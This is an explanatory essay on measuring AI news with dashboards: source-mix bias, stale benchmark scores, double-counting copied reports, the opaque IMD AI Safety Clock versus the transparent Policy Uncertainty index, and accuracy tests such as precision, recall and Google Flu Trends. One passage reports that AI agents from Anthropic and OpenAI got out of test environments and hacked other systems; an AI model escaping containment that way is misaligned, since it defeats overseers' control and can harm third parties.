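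Changing the mix of sources can distort a dashboard that tracks the tone of AI news. Suppose 20 percent of its articles come from North America, and the operator adds feeds until the share is 50 percent. If 33 percent of the North American articles and 14 percent of the rest are negative, the overall negative share rises from about 18 to 24 percent even though no outlet has changed its coverage. Comparing each outlet's AI articles with its other articles avoids the problem. By that measure, North American coverage was more favorable to AI than to other subjects.

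North American articles about AI were also 15 percentage points more likely than others to convey a cautionary message, such as a warning about risk or greed. Once Piper and Pearman allowed for the generally negative tone, the gap shrank to 5 points. There does seem to be some extra caution about AI in North American news, but much less than a simple count of warnings would suggest.

Outdated articles are probably a bigger problem for tracking capability, because they may have been accurate when they appeared. The reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 requires a system to work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in March 2026, in the paper *ARC-AGI-3*, people could solve all the environments and the leading AI models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on a setup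 adapted for OpenAI's models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted both results from ARC Prize that month in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

A dashboard that uses a language model to summarise its archive could easily report an outdated result. If 200 stored articles give the March result and ten give the November result, a summary that follows the majority will report that AI can barely attempt the test. Giving more weight to recent articles helps, but an article published in November may still repeat the March figure, so the program needs the date of the test itself.

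The opposite mistake is to report a rise from under 1 percent to 100 percent, which compares results from two different setups. On the standard setup, the score rose from under 1 percent to 70.3 percent in eight months, which is still a very large gain. The setup also affects how models rank. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, also from November, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. A dashboard that kept only each model's highest published score would put GPT-6.2 Astra first.

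The dashboard therefore needs to store the model, test version, setup and test date with every score. Statements about what AI can't do also need an expiry date, after which the dashboard stops showing them unless someone has repeated the test with a current model. Three months might be reasonable for a test whose scores are rising this fast.

### Counting one report three times

Repetition affects how confident a dashboard should be in a single claim, and the size of the error can be calculated. Suppose a rumour says that a company has trained a model with some surprising ability, and experience suggests that 20 percent of such rumours are true. The odds are then 1 to 4, or 0.25. A reporter with good contacts publishes a story confirming it. If such a story appears for 80 percent of true rumours and 20 percent of false ones, it is four times as likely when the rumour is true. Bayes' rule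 multiplies the odds by that ratio:

new odds = old odds × 4 = 0.25 × 4 = 1

Odds of 1 mean a probability of 50 percent. Now suppose the same story appears at three outlets because two of them copied the first. A program that treats the three copies as independent multiplies by 4 three times:

0.25 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 16

Odds of 16 to 1 mean a probability of 94 percent, but the correct figure is still 50 percent because the copies add no evidence. The error grows quickly with the number of copies.

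| Copies of one report | Probability if the program treats them as independent | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 80% | 50% |
| 3 | 94% | 50% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 50% |

If the dashboard displayed 100 such claims, each rated 94 percent likely to be true, its users would expect about six to be false, but about 50 would be. World Monitor's convergence rule is vulnerable to this error.

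Many articles fall somewhere between a copy and an independent report. A second outlet might call the company, get a vague answer and publish. Suppose that, once the first story is out, this happens for 90 percent of true rumours and 75 percent of false ones. The second article then multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.75, or 1.2, and the probability rises from 50 to about 55 percent. An operator can rarely measure these ratios precisely, but guessing 1.2 for a follow-up article is much better than using 4 by default.

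Repetition is good evidence that someone made a claim, but not that the claim is true. If fifty newspapers report that a company claims to have halved its costs, the company almost certainly said so, but the fifty articles may contain only one piece of evidence about whether costs fell by half. A program should store "the company claims it halved its costs" and "the company halved its costs" as separate statements, or its confidence in the first will carry over to the second.

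### A procedure for checking one report

Someone who wants to check a reported development can do so in four steps.

1. Find the origin. Follow the links and phrases such as "according to" back to the person or organisation that established the fact. Articles with the same origin count as one report. If no article names its source, shared wording or a shared mistake may reveal a common origin.
2. Establish the status. Decide whether the event is a rumour, a plan, an announcement or something that has happened. Headlines often drop words such as "plans", "may" and "up to", so this requires the full text.
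3. Open the primary page. Compare the date, the numbers and the exact wording with the news report. If no primary page exists yet, record that and decide what page would settle the matter.
4. Look for an independent measurement. Find somebody who ran a test or collected data without relying on the original source, and record the method and date.

The first three steps often take a few minutes. The fourth can take days or weeks, because outside testers need access to a model before they can measure anything. In the meantime, a dashboard can show the event and leave the measurement blank. Nobody can check every item this way, so it makes sense to start with reports that would trigger an alert or noticeably change an indicator.

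### A model release

On November 9, 2026, many outlets reported that Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2. The primary source is Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The title names two models, so the checker has to establish separately whether each one was released, when, and to whom.

The announcement also includes test results, including a score of 41.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often an AI agent's work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. The dashboard should list Anthropic as the source of that score, and its maintainers should look elsewhere for the independent measurement.

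Two organisations published scores for the model within days. Artificial Analysis gave it 65 on its Intelligence Index, on a page titled *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. In its November 11 newsletter, Epoch AI reported a score of 174 on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The previous record was 169. The two indices use some of the same kinds of tests, so they aren't perfectly independent of each other, but neither depends on press coverage.

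The release therefore passes all four steps, and the dashboard can count one new leading model. But a headline calling it the world's most capable model would have been out of date by November 17, when Epoch reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's new model had roughly tied with it.

### A company's revenue

Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion on November 17, 2026. China's Xinhua covered the results in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*. World Monitor gives Xinhua a red badge as state media, but that matters little here because Xinhua was only repeating Nvidia's figures, which anyone can check against the original.

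The status is clear because the figure describes sales in a quarter that had already ended. The primary sources are Nvidia's earnings release and its quarterly filing with the US securities regulator. Nvidia has a strong interest in good results, but misstating them to investors is illegal, so the filing is much more reliable than a claim in an advertisement. The date still needs care because Nvidia published the figure on November 17, but the sales took place over the preceding quarter.

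No fully independent measurement of Nvidia's revenue exists, but a checker can test whether the reported numbers are consistent. A rise of 103 percent to $115.8 billion implies about $57 billion a year earlier, which should match the previous year's filing. Spending reported by Nvidia's largest customers and sales reported by its suppliers provide a rougher check, although those companies' financial years may differ from Nvidia's.

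The revenue figure could still be misinterpreted. Data centres supplied about 93 percent of the revenue, or nearly $108 billion, so the figure is good evidence that companies are spending heavily on AI hardware. It doesn't show how many chips they received or how much better AI models became, so the dashboard should list it under investment.

### A plan to investigate

On December 4, 2026, Reuters reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Reuters attributed the news of the investigations to Bloomberg, so the two agencies' stories should count as one report. A program that ranked sources by authority would rank both highly and might count their agreement as confirmation.

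In October, The Next Web relayed a Euronews report that the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. If that is right, the Commission was already looking into the matter, which makes the later plan somewhat more plausible. But a request for information is not a formal investigation, so the dashboard should record the two separately and shouldn't count the October story as a second source for the December one.

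On December 5 the reported development was a plan, which doesn't count as enforcement under the stages set out earlier for regulation, so there were no enforcement actions to record. A program that matched the words "EU", "investigation" and "OpenAI" would probably have recorded one or two, and might have recorded them again if the Commission went ahead.

The missing primary page is a published decision or press release from the Commission announcing that it has opened proceedings. Until it appears, the dashboard can list the item as "planned, reported by Bloomberg" and schedule another check for January 2027. If the Commission opens the cases, the program changes the item's status and uses the date of the decision. If there is still no decision by that check, the item should stay on the page as a plan that hasn't happened, since the Commission may have delayed it, dropped it or never settled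 on it.

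## Combining many signals into one score

Checking reports one at a time gives a dashboard a list of reliably reported events, but many readers want a single answer. A composite score combines several indicators or judgements into one number. Its designers have to decide what to include, how to put a model release and a new law on the same scale, and how much weight to give each. The IMD AI Safety Clock is a useful example because IMD, a business school, explains the Clock's purpose in detail but says little about how it calculates the score.

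### The Clock's five readings

The Clock's scale covers the 60 minutes from 11 p.m. to midnight (IMD, 2024). Midnight represents serious harm from "uncontrolled artificial general intelligence", which IMD defines as a system that excels at cognitive tasks, works without supervision in many settings and can act on the physical world. The table lists every reading up to March 2026, with the average monthly change since the previous reading.

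| Date | Minutes to midnight | Movement per month | Some of the reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 29 | | Rapid advances in language models |
| December 2024 | 26 | 1.0 | AI agents, open-source models, military partnerships |
| February 2025 | 24 | 0.9 | Cheap open models such as DeepSeek's, US deregulation |
| September 2025 | 20 | 0.6 | GPT-5, company-wide use of agents, AI weapons |
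| March 2026 | 18 | 0.3 | Mainstream use of agents, humanoid robots, the Pentagon's AI strategy |

The Clock's page still showed 18 minutes in early September 2026, and the school doesn't appear to have announced a move since.

When IMD (2025) moved the Clock to 20 minutes, it called the four-minute jump the largest so far and wrote that the first year's movement highlighted an accelerating pace of risk. The jump was the largest partly because almost seven months had passed since the previous update. The Clock's monthly rate of movement has slowed with every update, whether measured in minutes or as a percentage of the minutes remaining.

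The Clock may have slowed only because the people who set it are leaving themselves room, since at its original pace of a minute a month it would reach midnight in February 2027. The slowdown therefore doesn't mean that the risk is growing more slowly, but a reader can't take both the commentary and the numbers at face value.

The long gap after March 2026 is also hard to interpret. Scores on the ARC-AGI-3 reasoning test rose sharply between March and November, but the Clock apparently did not move. That may be consistent with its rules. IMD wrote in March that the next move would probably depend less on another powerful model than on AI crossing certain thresholds, such as agents running continuously across organisations with minimal human oversight. IMD set no numbers for these thresholds, so outsiders can't tell whether AI has crossed one.

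### What the program does and what people decide

The Clock's inputs are over 1,000 websites, 3,470 news feeds, expert reports and manual desk research. A private dashboard collects the web material automatically. At the launch, IMD (2024) wrote that a team of experts had set the time, with the dashboard supporting their evaluation. The reading is therefore a judgement, but IMD does not specify in its description how much sorting or scoring the program does before the experts make it.

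The reported number of feeds was 3,470 at the launch, three months later and on the school's page in 2026, although feeds close and break all the time. Electronics Media's *AI Safety Clock shows current level of risk to humanity*, a trade-press version of the launch announcement, instead mentions announcements from over 3,500 companies and governments. Most likely, nobody has updated the description on the school's page, which still calls OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, "recently introduced". The school promised there to update its methodology regularly, but the page has no record of changes, so a reader can't tell whether the people who chose 29 and the people who chose 18 followed the same method.

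The experts assess three dimensions. Sophistication is how well AI reasons and solves problems, autonomy is how far it can act without human input, and execution is its ability to affect the physical world, including infrastructure and weapons. Neither the methodology page nor the articles announcing each move give any dimension scores, weights, or datasets. The September 2025 article has a table of the dimensions at each reading, but it contains phrases such as "Proliferation of autonomous agents" instead of scores.

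The experts use the categories loosely. For February 2025, the phrases in the execution column include deregulation and a corporate shift away from safety, neither of which is an ability to affect the physical world. If regulation is also assessed separately, a single decision to deregulate could count twice.

According to IMD's *AI on the brink* (2024), meaningful guardrails move the Clock away from midnight. The article reports that Europe's AI Act helped push the Clock back and that the veto of an AI safety bill in California moved it closer. But the published reading was 29 minutes both at the launch in September and when the article appeared in November. Any such movements took place within the assessment, and outsiders cannot see how large they were.

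The same problem affects the March 2026 reading. The developments behind it include new EU penalties and a US effort to set standards for AI agents, which should have pushed the Clock back, and many others that pushed it forward. The net change over six months was two minutes forward. The result would be the same if technology had added two minutes of risk and regulation had removed none, or if technology had added six and regulation had removed four.

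Michael Wade, the IMD professor who created the Clock, has also divided the risk into four phases: low, medium, high and critical. In 2024 the Indonesian technology magazine InfoKomputer reported these phases and his view that the world was passing from medium to high, but it didn't give the boundaries between them. This is a guess, but if each phase covered 15 minutes, the high phase would start at 30 minutes to midnight, which fits the Clock's first reading of 29, and the critical phase would start at 15, three minutes from the March 2026 reading.

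IMD defends its use of judgement by citing research that combined assessments from people with diverse expertise tend to be more accurate, especially when each person works independently. This is a good argument for using a panel, but to judge the panel's score, readers would need to know how many people were on it, whether they worked separately and how far apart their answers were. IMD publishes none of this. Seeing the disagreements is more important because IMD also writes that "few, if any, true experts exist" on the risk from artificial general intelligence.

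### How much the weights matter

An invented example shows how much the missing weights could matter. Suppose a panel scores AI at 8 out of 10 for sophistication, 6 for autonomy and 4 for execution. The composite score S is the weighted average of the three, and a score of 10 means midnight:

minutes to midnight = 60 × (1 − S/10)

| Weights for sophistication, autonomy and execution | S | Minutes to midnight |
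|---|---|---|
| One third each | 6.0 | 24.0 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 6.6 | 20.4 |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 5.4 | 27.6 |

All three rows describe the same AI systems, and none of the weightings is unreasonable. Someone who thinks intelligence is the main danger would choose the second row, and someone more worried about weapons and power grids would choose the third. Those two rows differ by 7.2 minutes. The real Clock's entire recorded movement, from September 2024 to March 2026, was 11 minutes, so changing the weights could move it almost two thirds as far.

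Even when the weights stay fixed, they affect the trend as well as the level whenever the dimensions move differently. Suppose sophistication rises from 8 to 9 while new rules on military use lower execution from 4 to 3. With equal weights, the Clock doesn't move. With the weights in the second row, it moves 1.8 minutes towards midnight, and with those in the third row, it moves 1.8 minutes away.

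The panel's scores are just as influential. With equal weights, one extra point on one dimension moves the Clock by two minutes, the size of the entire March 2026 adjustment. If a release of AI agents raises the scores for sophistication and autonomy by one point each, the Clock moves by four minutes.

The formula used to combine scores can change the result substantially. A weighted average lets a high score on one dimension make up for a low score on another, but IMD, which runs the AI Safety Clock, argues that even a highly sophisticated and autonomous AI poses limited risk if it can't carry out its plans. If AI scored 8 out of 10 for sophistication, 6 for autonomy and 0 for execution, an equally weighted average would put the Clock at 32 minutes to midnight, close to its first reading, although by IMD's argument the risk should be small. Multiplying the scores would fit the argument better,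 because a zero on any dimension would make the total zero and put the Clock at 11 p.m.

Multiplying the original scores of 8, 6 and 4 gives 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.192, or 48.5 minutes to midnight, about twice as far away as the average. Taking the cube root of that product, a common way of averaging numbers that multiply, brings this down to 25.4 minutes. The school may have good reasons for its method, and it may not use a formula at all. Either way, readers can't work out from "18 minutes" what the panel thought about AI.

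### Gizmodo's criticism and IMD's reply

The technology site Gizmodo criticized the Clock soon after its launch in *For the Love of God, Stop Making Inscrutable Doomsday Clocks*. The article contrasts it with the Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists created in 1947 to warn of nuclear war. It concedes that the Bulletin's clock may also look inscrutable, but argues that specialists in nuclear weapons and other technologies publish work that supports it all year, and it finds no comparable scientific backing for IMD's version. It also describes fear of all-powerful AI as another kind of hype that distracts from harms AI already causes, such as fake nude images.

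The article also criticises Wade's funding. TONOMUS, a subsidiary of NEOM, the city that Saudi Arabia is trying to build in the desert, funded his professorship and his research centre. IMD (2024) had itself announced the grant three months before it launched the Clock. An advisory board with three members from each side would oversee the centre, and Wade said that the researchers would work "freely and independently". By August 2026, the centre's page at IMD no longer carried the TONOMUS name, with no explanation of whether the funding had ended.

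The funding is relevant, but it's weak evidence against the reading. Gizmodo doesn't show that the funder influenced a decision, and it isn't obvious which reading a company selling AI infrastructure would prefer. The complaint about inscrutability is much stronger. It also makes the funding matter more, because readers can't check the unpublished scores and weights for bias and have to trust the panel.

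The Clock has also moved only towards midnight. According to ITWeb, the Bulletin's clock has moved forward 18 times and back eight, and stood at 85 seconds to midnight in 2026. This comparison doesn't prove much, because if each move of the newer clock had the same 18 in 26 chance of being forward, four forward moves in a row would happen about 23 percent of the time.

IMD responds to such criticism by saying that the Clock doesn't make predictions. It says the Clock aims to "raise awareness, not alarm", and that its numbers are meant to highlight trends and start discussions. The school compares predicting uncontrolled AI to betting on a lottery that may have no ticket. Wade made a stronger claim in TIME in October 2024. He called the reading "a measure of just how close we are" to the tipping point, said it rested on "hard data", and wrote that the world was about halfway there.

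These descriptions need different amounts of evidence. The Clock is fine as a symbol meant to raise awareness, because that doesn't need a formula. To signal trends, it would have to use the same method at every reading, and the school hasn't documented that it does. To measure closeness, it would need some reason to believe that midnight is where the panel put it, and nobody has one, because no one has observed the event that midnight represents. It is safest to read the Clock as a small group's opinion, informed by a lot of news, that the risk has grown since September 2024.

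### A news index with a published recipe

A score built from news can be far more open than this. Baker, Bloom and Davis (2016), in *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty*, set out to measure how uncertain Americans were about economic policy, which is about as hard to observe as AI risk. Their index counts articles in ten named newspapers, starting in January 1985. An article counts if it contains at least one term from each of three groups:

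- "economic" or "economy";
- "uncertain" or "uncertainty";
- "Congress", "deficit", "Federal Reserve", "legislation", "regulation" or "White House", including variants such as "regulatory".

The scaling takes a few steps. For newspaper i in month t, the program divides the number of matching articles by all the articles the paper published, which gives a share, Xᵢₜ. It divides that share by σᵢ, the standard deviation of the paper's monthly shares from 1985 to 2009, so that a paper whose coverage swings wildly doesn't dominate. It then averages the results across the newspapers to get Zₜ. Finally, it rescales the series so that its average from 1985 to 2009 is 100:

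index = 100 × Zₜ / M

where M is the average of Zₜ over those years. An index of 150 therefore means that the scaled coverage is 50 percent above its average for the period. Unlike a clock, the index has no end point, so nobody has to decide where disaster lies.

Suppose an index uses only two newspapers. Matching articles normally make up 1 percent of articles in paper A, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, and 0.2 percent in paper B, with a standard deviation of 0.05 points. One month the shares rise to 1.2 and 0.3 percent. Dividing them by the standard deviations gives 3 and 6, which average 4.5. The normal shares, scaled the same way, are 2.5 and 4, which average 3.25, so the index is 100 × 4.5/3.25, or 138. Averaging the raw shares would have given 125. Scaling therefore acts as a weighting, which here gives more influence to the steadier paper. Because this choice is visible, anyone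 who disagrees with it can change it and recalculate the index.

Baker and colleagues chose the search terms through a reading exercise that took six months to design and another 18 to run. Trained students, working from a 65-page guide, read 12,009 articles and judged whether each discussed uncertainty about economic policy. About a quarter of the articles went to more than one reader to check quality. The researchers then took 15 policy words that came up often in the relevant passages and tested about 32,000 combinations of them. They kept the combination with the lowest sum of two error rates, one for articles wrongly included and one for articles wrongly left out.

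An index based on the students' judgements correlated with one based on the program's at 0.86 by quarter from 1985 to 2012, and at 0.93 by year from 1900 to 2010. The quarterly correlation is high, but the two series share only about 74 percent of their variation, so a modest quarterly change might reflect the program's errors. More reassuringly, the gap between the two series wasn't related to economic growth or to the level of uncertainty. For an AI index, the equivalent check would be whether the program's errors grow when companies promote their products more heavily.

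The index also handles some bursts of news coverage well. A newspaper database contains more than 8,000 articles about the partial US government shutdowns between November 1995 and January 1996. Only 1 percent of them mention both the economy and uncertainty, and the index shows no large spike.

The researchers also compute a daily index from around 1,500 newspapers, but the set of papers in that archive changes over time, which could distort long-term comparisons. They therefore rely mainly on the ten papers, a very different approach from advertising 3,470 feeds.

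### Reproducible doesn't mean right

Others have reused this method. The World Bank's *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index (EPU)* repeats the scaling steps with a longer list of words for uncertainty, including "risky" and "unpredictable". *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* (2026) applies the method to Polish newspapers and warns that changes in the set of newspapers can distort the index. The data for these indices are free to download under an open licence, according to uufinance's *Economic Policy Uncertainty Indices*.

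Openness has also made the index easier to criticise. *Uncertainty over Uncertainty* (2020) examines the assumption that newspaper articles can stand in for economic uncertainty. It also quotes the rules the human readers followed. An article had to connect policy with its economic consequences, and didn't count if it discussed policy in one part and economic uncertainty in another. A keyword search can't apply that rule because it accepts any article with a word from each group.

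The reading exercise also can't show how many relevant articles use words outside the search terms, such as "unclear" and "business". Only 0.5 percent of the articles in the ten newspapers contain terms from both the economy and uncertainty groups, so the researchers sampled only from those articles, which saved the students from reading thousands of irrelevant pages. Critics can make objections this specific only because the researchers published what they did. Gizmodo, by contrast, could say little about the AI Safety Clock's method except that there was nothing to examine.

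### What a reproducible AI score would need

The table compares what the two projects have made available.

| What an outsider needs | Economic Policy Uncertainty index | AI Safety Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Ten named newspapers | The number of websites and feeds |
| Rule for what counts | Exact search terms | A list of topics |
| Scaling | A formula and a base period | The ends of the scale, 11 p.m. and midnight |
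| Weights | Equal, after scaling | None published |
| Data | Free to download | The readings and articles explaining them |
| Human check | 12,009 articles and a public guide | Expert judgement, without individual scores |

The makers of an AI score can't fully copy the newspaper index's method, because they would want to include judgements that a keyword search can't make. They could still list the items they considered, with a date, a link and the dimension each one affected, even where copyright prevents them from sharing the articles. They would also have to publish the weights and the formula, ideally with the range of scores that other plausible weights would give. In the invented example, they would report "24 minutes, or between 20 and 28 depending on the weights", which is less striking than "24 minutes" but much more informative.

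Each score also needs a written definition. A scale for autonomy might give 4 points when AI agents can usually finish an hour of skilled work without help, 6 points for a day's work and 8 for a month's. Two panels using this scale would at least be judging the same thing, even if some people disputed the steps. IMD's threshold of agents running continuously across organisations could be usable if the school specified how many organisations, for how long, and what counts as minimal oversight.

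The panel's individual scores show how precise the result is. Suppose five people score execution at 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The average is 4, with a standard error of about 0.7 points. If they disagree as much about the other two dimensions, and their disagreements on each are independent, the equally weighted clock has a standard error of about 2.4 minutes, which is more than the Clock moved in March 2026. A change between two readings can be more precise if the same people score both, because someone who always scores high raises both readings by a similar amount. This is a reason to keep the panel stable and to record who leaves.

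When the scoring method changes, the operator should recalculate past scores or publish both versions for a while. Otherwise, a change in the score caused by new weights looks like a change in AI progress.

The most direct test would be to give the same items, scales and weights to a second panel that hasn't seen the first panel's answer. If the two panels chose 17 and 19 minutes, readers could have some confidence that the number reflects the evidence and not just who was on the panel. An announced two-minute move in the clock would mean very little if they chose 12 and 30.

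## Testing whether a dashboard is accurate

A second panel can check a judgement about AI risk, but most of what a dashboard shows is more concrete. If it reports 30 model releases in a quarter, a reviewer can check how many of them happened and how many others it missed. This takes a few days of careful reading and is easy to get wrong, as the errors behind World Monitor's withdrawn forecast scorecard show.

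### Building the reference list

A reference list is a carefully checked list of real events to compare with the dashboard's output. The operator first sets the counting rule and the period, for example all general-purpose models that first became available to the public between July and September. Someone then compiles the list from developers' release notes, Hugging Face, and cloud providers' catalogues, without looking at the dashboard.

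Suppose the independently made list has 40 releases and the dashboard found 30 of them. Its recall is then 75 percent. If the compiler had started from the dashboard's 30 releases and added two more from memory, recall would have appeared to be 30 out of 32, or 94 percent, because the other eight missed releases would be on neither list. Even an independently made list will have gaps, which the two-list method described earlier can help estimate.

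Two people should also label a sample of the same items separately, because some cases are ambiguous even for careful readers. Suppose they each read 200 articles and decide whether each one reports a new model. They both say yes to 16 and no to 172, and they disagree about 12, with each saying yes to six of those. They agree on 94 percent of the articles, which sounds excellent. But each said yes to only 11 percent, so two people answering at random at those rates would agree 80 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

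κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.94 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804) = 0.69

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. At 0.69, the rule is usable but still open to interpretation. A program's error rate doesn't mean much if people can't agree on what counts as a release, so the two readers should discuss the 12 disputed articles, rewrite the rule where it was unclear and label a new sample.

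### Precision, recall and latency

The tester next matches the dashboard's entries to the events on the list. The matching rule might require the same developer, the same model and a date within three days, and each event can match only one entry. Suppose the list has 40 releases for the quarter and the dashboard has 50 entries. Thirty entries match different releases, eight repeat a release that already has a match, and 12 are wrong. If repeats count as errors, precision is 30 out of 50, or 60 percent. If they count as correct, it is 38 out of 50, or 76 percent. Someone reading the headlines may not mind repeats, but they are errors for anyone using the total. In this example, the dashboard's total is 10 too high even though it missed 10 releases.

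When the base rate is low, measuring recall from a list of known events takes far less reading than checking a random sample of the articles that the program rejected. In the example from the beginning, the program rejected 9,700 of 10,000 articles, and 20 of the rejected articles were real reports. A random sample of 500 rejected articles would therefore contain about one real report.

Average latency can look good because a dashboard misses the difficult events. Suppose 16 of the 40 releases appeared on the dashboard within an hour, 24 within a day and 30 within a week, and the other ten never appeared. The median latency is under an hour for the 30 releases it found, but between an hour and a day for all 40. It is more informative to report the share of all releases found over time, which here is 40 percent after an hour, 60 percent after a day and 75 percent after a week.

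### How much a small test can show

Forty events are few, so the measured recall is only a rough estimate. A common way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. For a measured share p among n cases, it runs between

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. With p = 0.75 and n = 40, the interval runs from about 60 to 86 percent. The same recall measured on 400 events would give 71 to 79 percent. The formula treats the events as a random sample, so it says nothing about a period in which the news is very different.

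An operator should repeat the test after any change of sources, models or instructions. Suppose a new language model raises recall from 30 to 34 out of 40 on the same list. It finds six releases that the old model missed, but misses two that the old model found. If the two models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as six to two would happen 29 percent of the time, so the four extra releases are weak evidence of improvement.

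When an operator tests many sets of instructions on the same list and keeps the best, the winning score tends to overstate true recall. Suppose 20 sets each have a true recall of 75 percent and make independent errors. The best of them will typically find about 35 of the 40 events by luck, for an apparent recall of 88 percent. The operator can use one list to choose the instructions but needs a second, unused list to measure how well they work.

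### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends is a well-known example of a system that fitted its reference data well and then became inaccurate. Google used the frequency of certain searches to estimate what share of visits to American doctors were for flu-like illness. The estimates were meant to arrive sooner than the official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which were usually about two weeks late.

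To build the first version, Google's engineers searched 50 million search terms for those that best matched just 1,152 data points. With so many candidates, some terms will match by coincidence. The engineers removed searches about high-school basketball, which also rise in winter, but the system was still partly detecting winter rather than flu. It missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which began outside the usual season.

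Google updated the system that year, but the new version overestimated flu in 100 out of 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013. At one point in the 2012–2013 season, its estimate was more than double the CDC's. Alarming news coverage can't easily explain two years of errors in the same direction, though it may have prompted some extra searches. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, a follow-up covering the 2013–2014 season, points to changes in Google's search engine and to the engineers' decision not to use earlier CDC reports or seasonal patterns. Google began suggesting additional searches in 2011 and showing possible diagnoses for symptoms in 2012. Both changes could have led people with a cold to search for flu.

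A much simpler method did better. It projected the CDC's old figures forward, with an adjustment for the season.

| Method | Average error, in percentage points of doctor visits |
|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 0.49 |
| Older CDC figures and the season | 0.31 |
| Both combined | 0.23 |

Google's data were still useful, since adding them to the simple method cut its error by a quarter. But the correlation between Google's estimates and the flu could not have shown this, because winter alone produces a high correlation. An AI dashboard needs a similarly simple comparison. If companies released 12 leading models last quarter, a simple forecast for this quarter is 12 again, and a dashboard should be able to be more accurate than that.

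As with Google's changes to its search engine, a supplier's update to a search engine or language model can change an AI dashboard's counts even if the operator has changed nothing. The operator may not hear about the update, so it makes sense to rerun the dashboard on a fixed set of stored articles every month and compare the labels. Errors are also harder to detect in AI dashboards because no agency publishes an official weekly count of AI events, whereas Google's error was visible because the CDC kept publishing its figures.

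### GDELT and ICEWS

News databases have done poorly in the same kind of test. Wang, Kennedy and colleagues (2016) examined protest records in GDELT and in ICEWS, a similarly automated crisis-warning system run by the defence company Lockheed Martin. They compared both with the Gold Standard Report, a list of Latin American protests that analysts at the non-profit MITRE Corporation compiled by hand from news reports.

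Across Latin America, the counts from both databases correlated only weakly with the hand-made list, averaging 0.22 for GDELT and 0.23 for ICEWS. Squaring those figures shows that each database shared only about 5 percent of its variation with the list. The two automatic systems correlated slightly better with each other, at 0.32. Agreement improved during large surges, such as the Venezuelan protests of early 2014, and when the researchers compared weekly or monthly counts instead of daily ones.

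A low correlation doesn't show which source is wrong, and some of the disagreement probably comes from different aims. ICEWS was designed for strategic events, often between states, while MITRE's list covers local disputes. So Wang and colleagues also checked whether individual GDELT records described real protests. They began with 344,481 protest records that had a working link to the article. Removing duplicates and records unlikely to be about a current protest left 113,932, of which only 49.5 percent referred to actual protests. They reported that 21 percent of all working links led to a true protest. The counts above imply about 16 percent, and the difference may come from how duplicates were counted.

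About 80 percent of the ICEWS records that passed a keyword filter were protests, though somewhat under a fifth of ICEWS records were duplicates. Because the 80 percent covers only filtered records, GDELT's 49.5 percent is a closer comparison than the 21 percent figure, and ICEWS still did clearly better.

GDELT's designers never meant it to remove duplicates, and some users treat repeated records as a sign that an event is important. The mistake is treating the number of records as the number of protests.

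The finding about surges and longer periods probably applies to AI news too. A dashboard may correctly show that November had far more releases than October but be nearly useless for comparing Tuesday with Wednesday. An operator can find the shortest reliable period by checking how closely the dashboard's daily, weekly and monthly counts correlate with those from a reference list.

Even MITRE's careful list depends on the press, so it omits events that no outlet reports, as do the other databases. David Lazer, one of the researchers, described this limitation to Northeastern University.

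### EMBERS and its outside evaluator

EMBERS had a much stricter test than most monitoring systems because an outside organization scored its forecasts. A team led by Virginia Tech built it for IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, to forecast protests in ten Latin American countries from news, social media, food prices and other public data. From November 2012, the system emailed each forecast to IARPA and MITRE as soon as it was made. MITRE scored the forecasts each month against the Gold Standard Report, a list of actual protests. The developers had no part in compiling that list, according to *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014).

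Each forecast gave a date, a city, the group that would protest, the reason and a probability. A forecast could match a protest only if both were in the same country, the protest was within seven days of the predicted date, and EMBERS had sent the forecast before a newspaper reported the protest. A program then paired forecasts with protests one to one, choosing the pairs that gave the highest total quality score. Each pair could score up to 4, with one point each for the date, place, type of protest and group.

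IARPA set targets in advance. The results come from Muthiah, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *EMBERS at 4 years*.

| Measure | Month 12: target, result | Month 24: target, result | Month 36: target, result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.50, 0.59 | 0.65, 0.94 | 0.80, 0.87 |
| Recall | 0.50, 0.80 | 0.65, 0.65 | 0.80, 0.79 |
| Quality, out of 4 | 3.0, 2.57 | 3.25, 3.1 | 3.5, 3.4 |
| Lead time in days | 1, 3.89 | 3, 7.54 | 7, 9.76 |

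EMBERS's precision improved greatly in its second year and then fell slightly. Its recall fell from 0.80 to 0.65 in that second year, probably because the developers, who could adjust how many forecasts it sent, had chosen to send fewer and safer ones. The month 36 result is the most impressive because precision and recall were both high. If a dashboard reports only one of these numbers, an improvement may just reflect a change in its threshold.

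An average can also hide large differences between countries. In one month that Ramakrishnan and colleagues reported, EMBERS had 100 percent recall and 45 percent precision in Brazil, which means it sent more than two forecasts for every protest there. In Colombia, it had 59 percent recall and 94 percent precision. For AI news, the equivalent would be separate results for American and Chinese companies, or for open and closed models.

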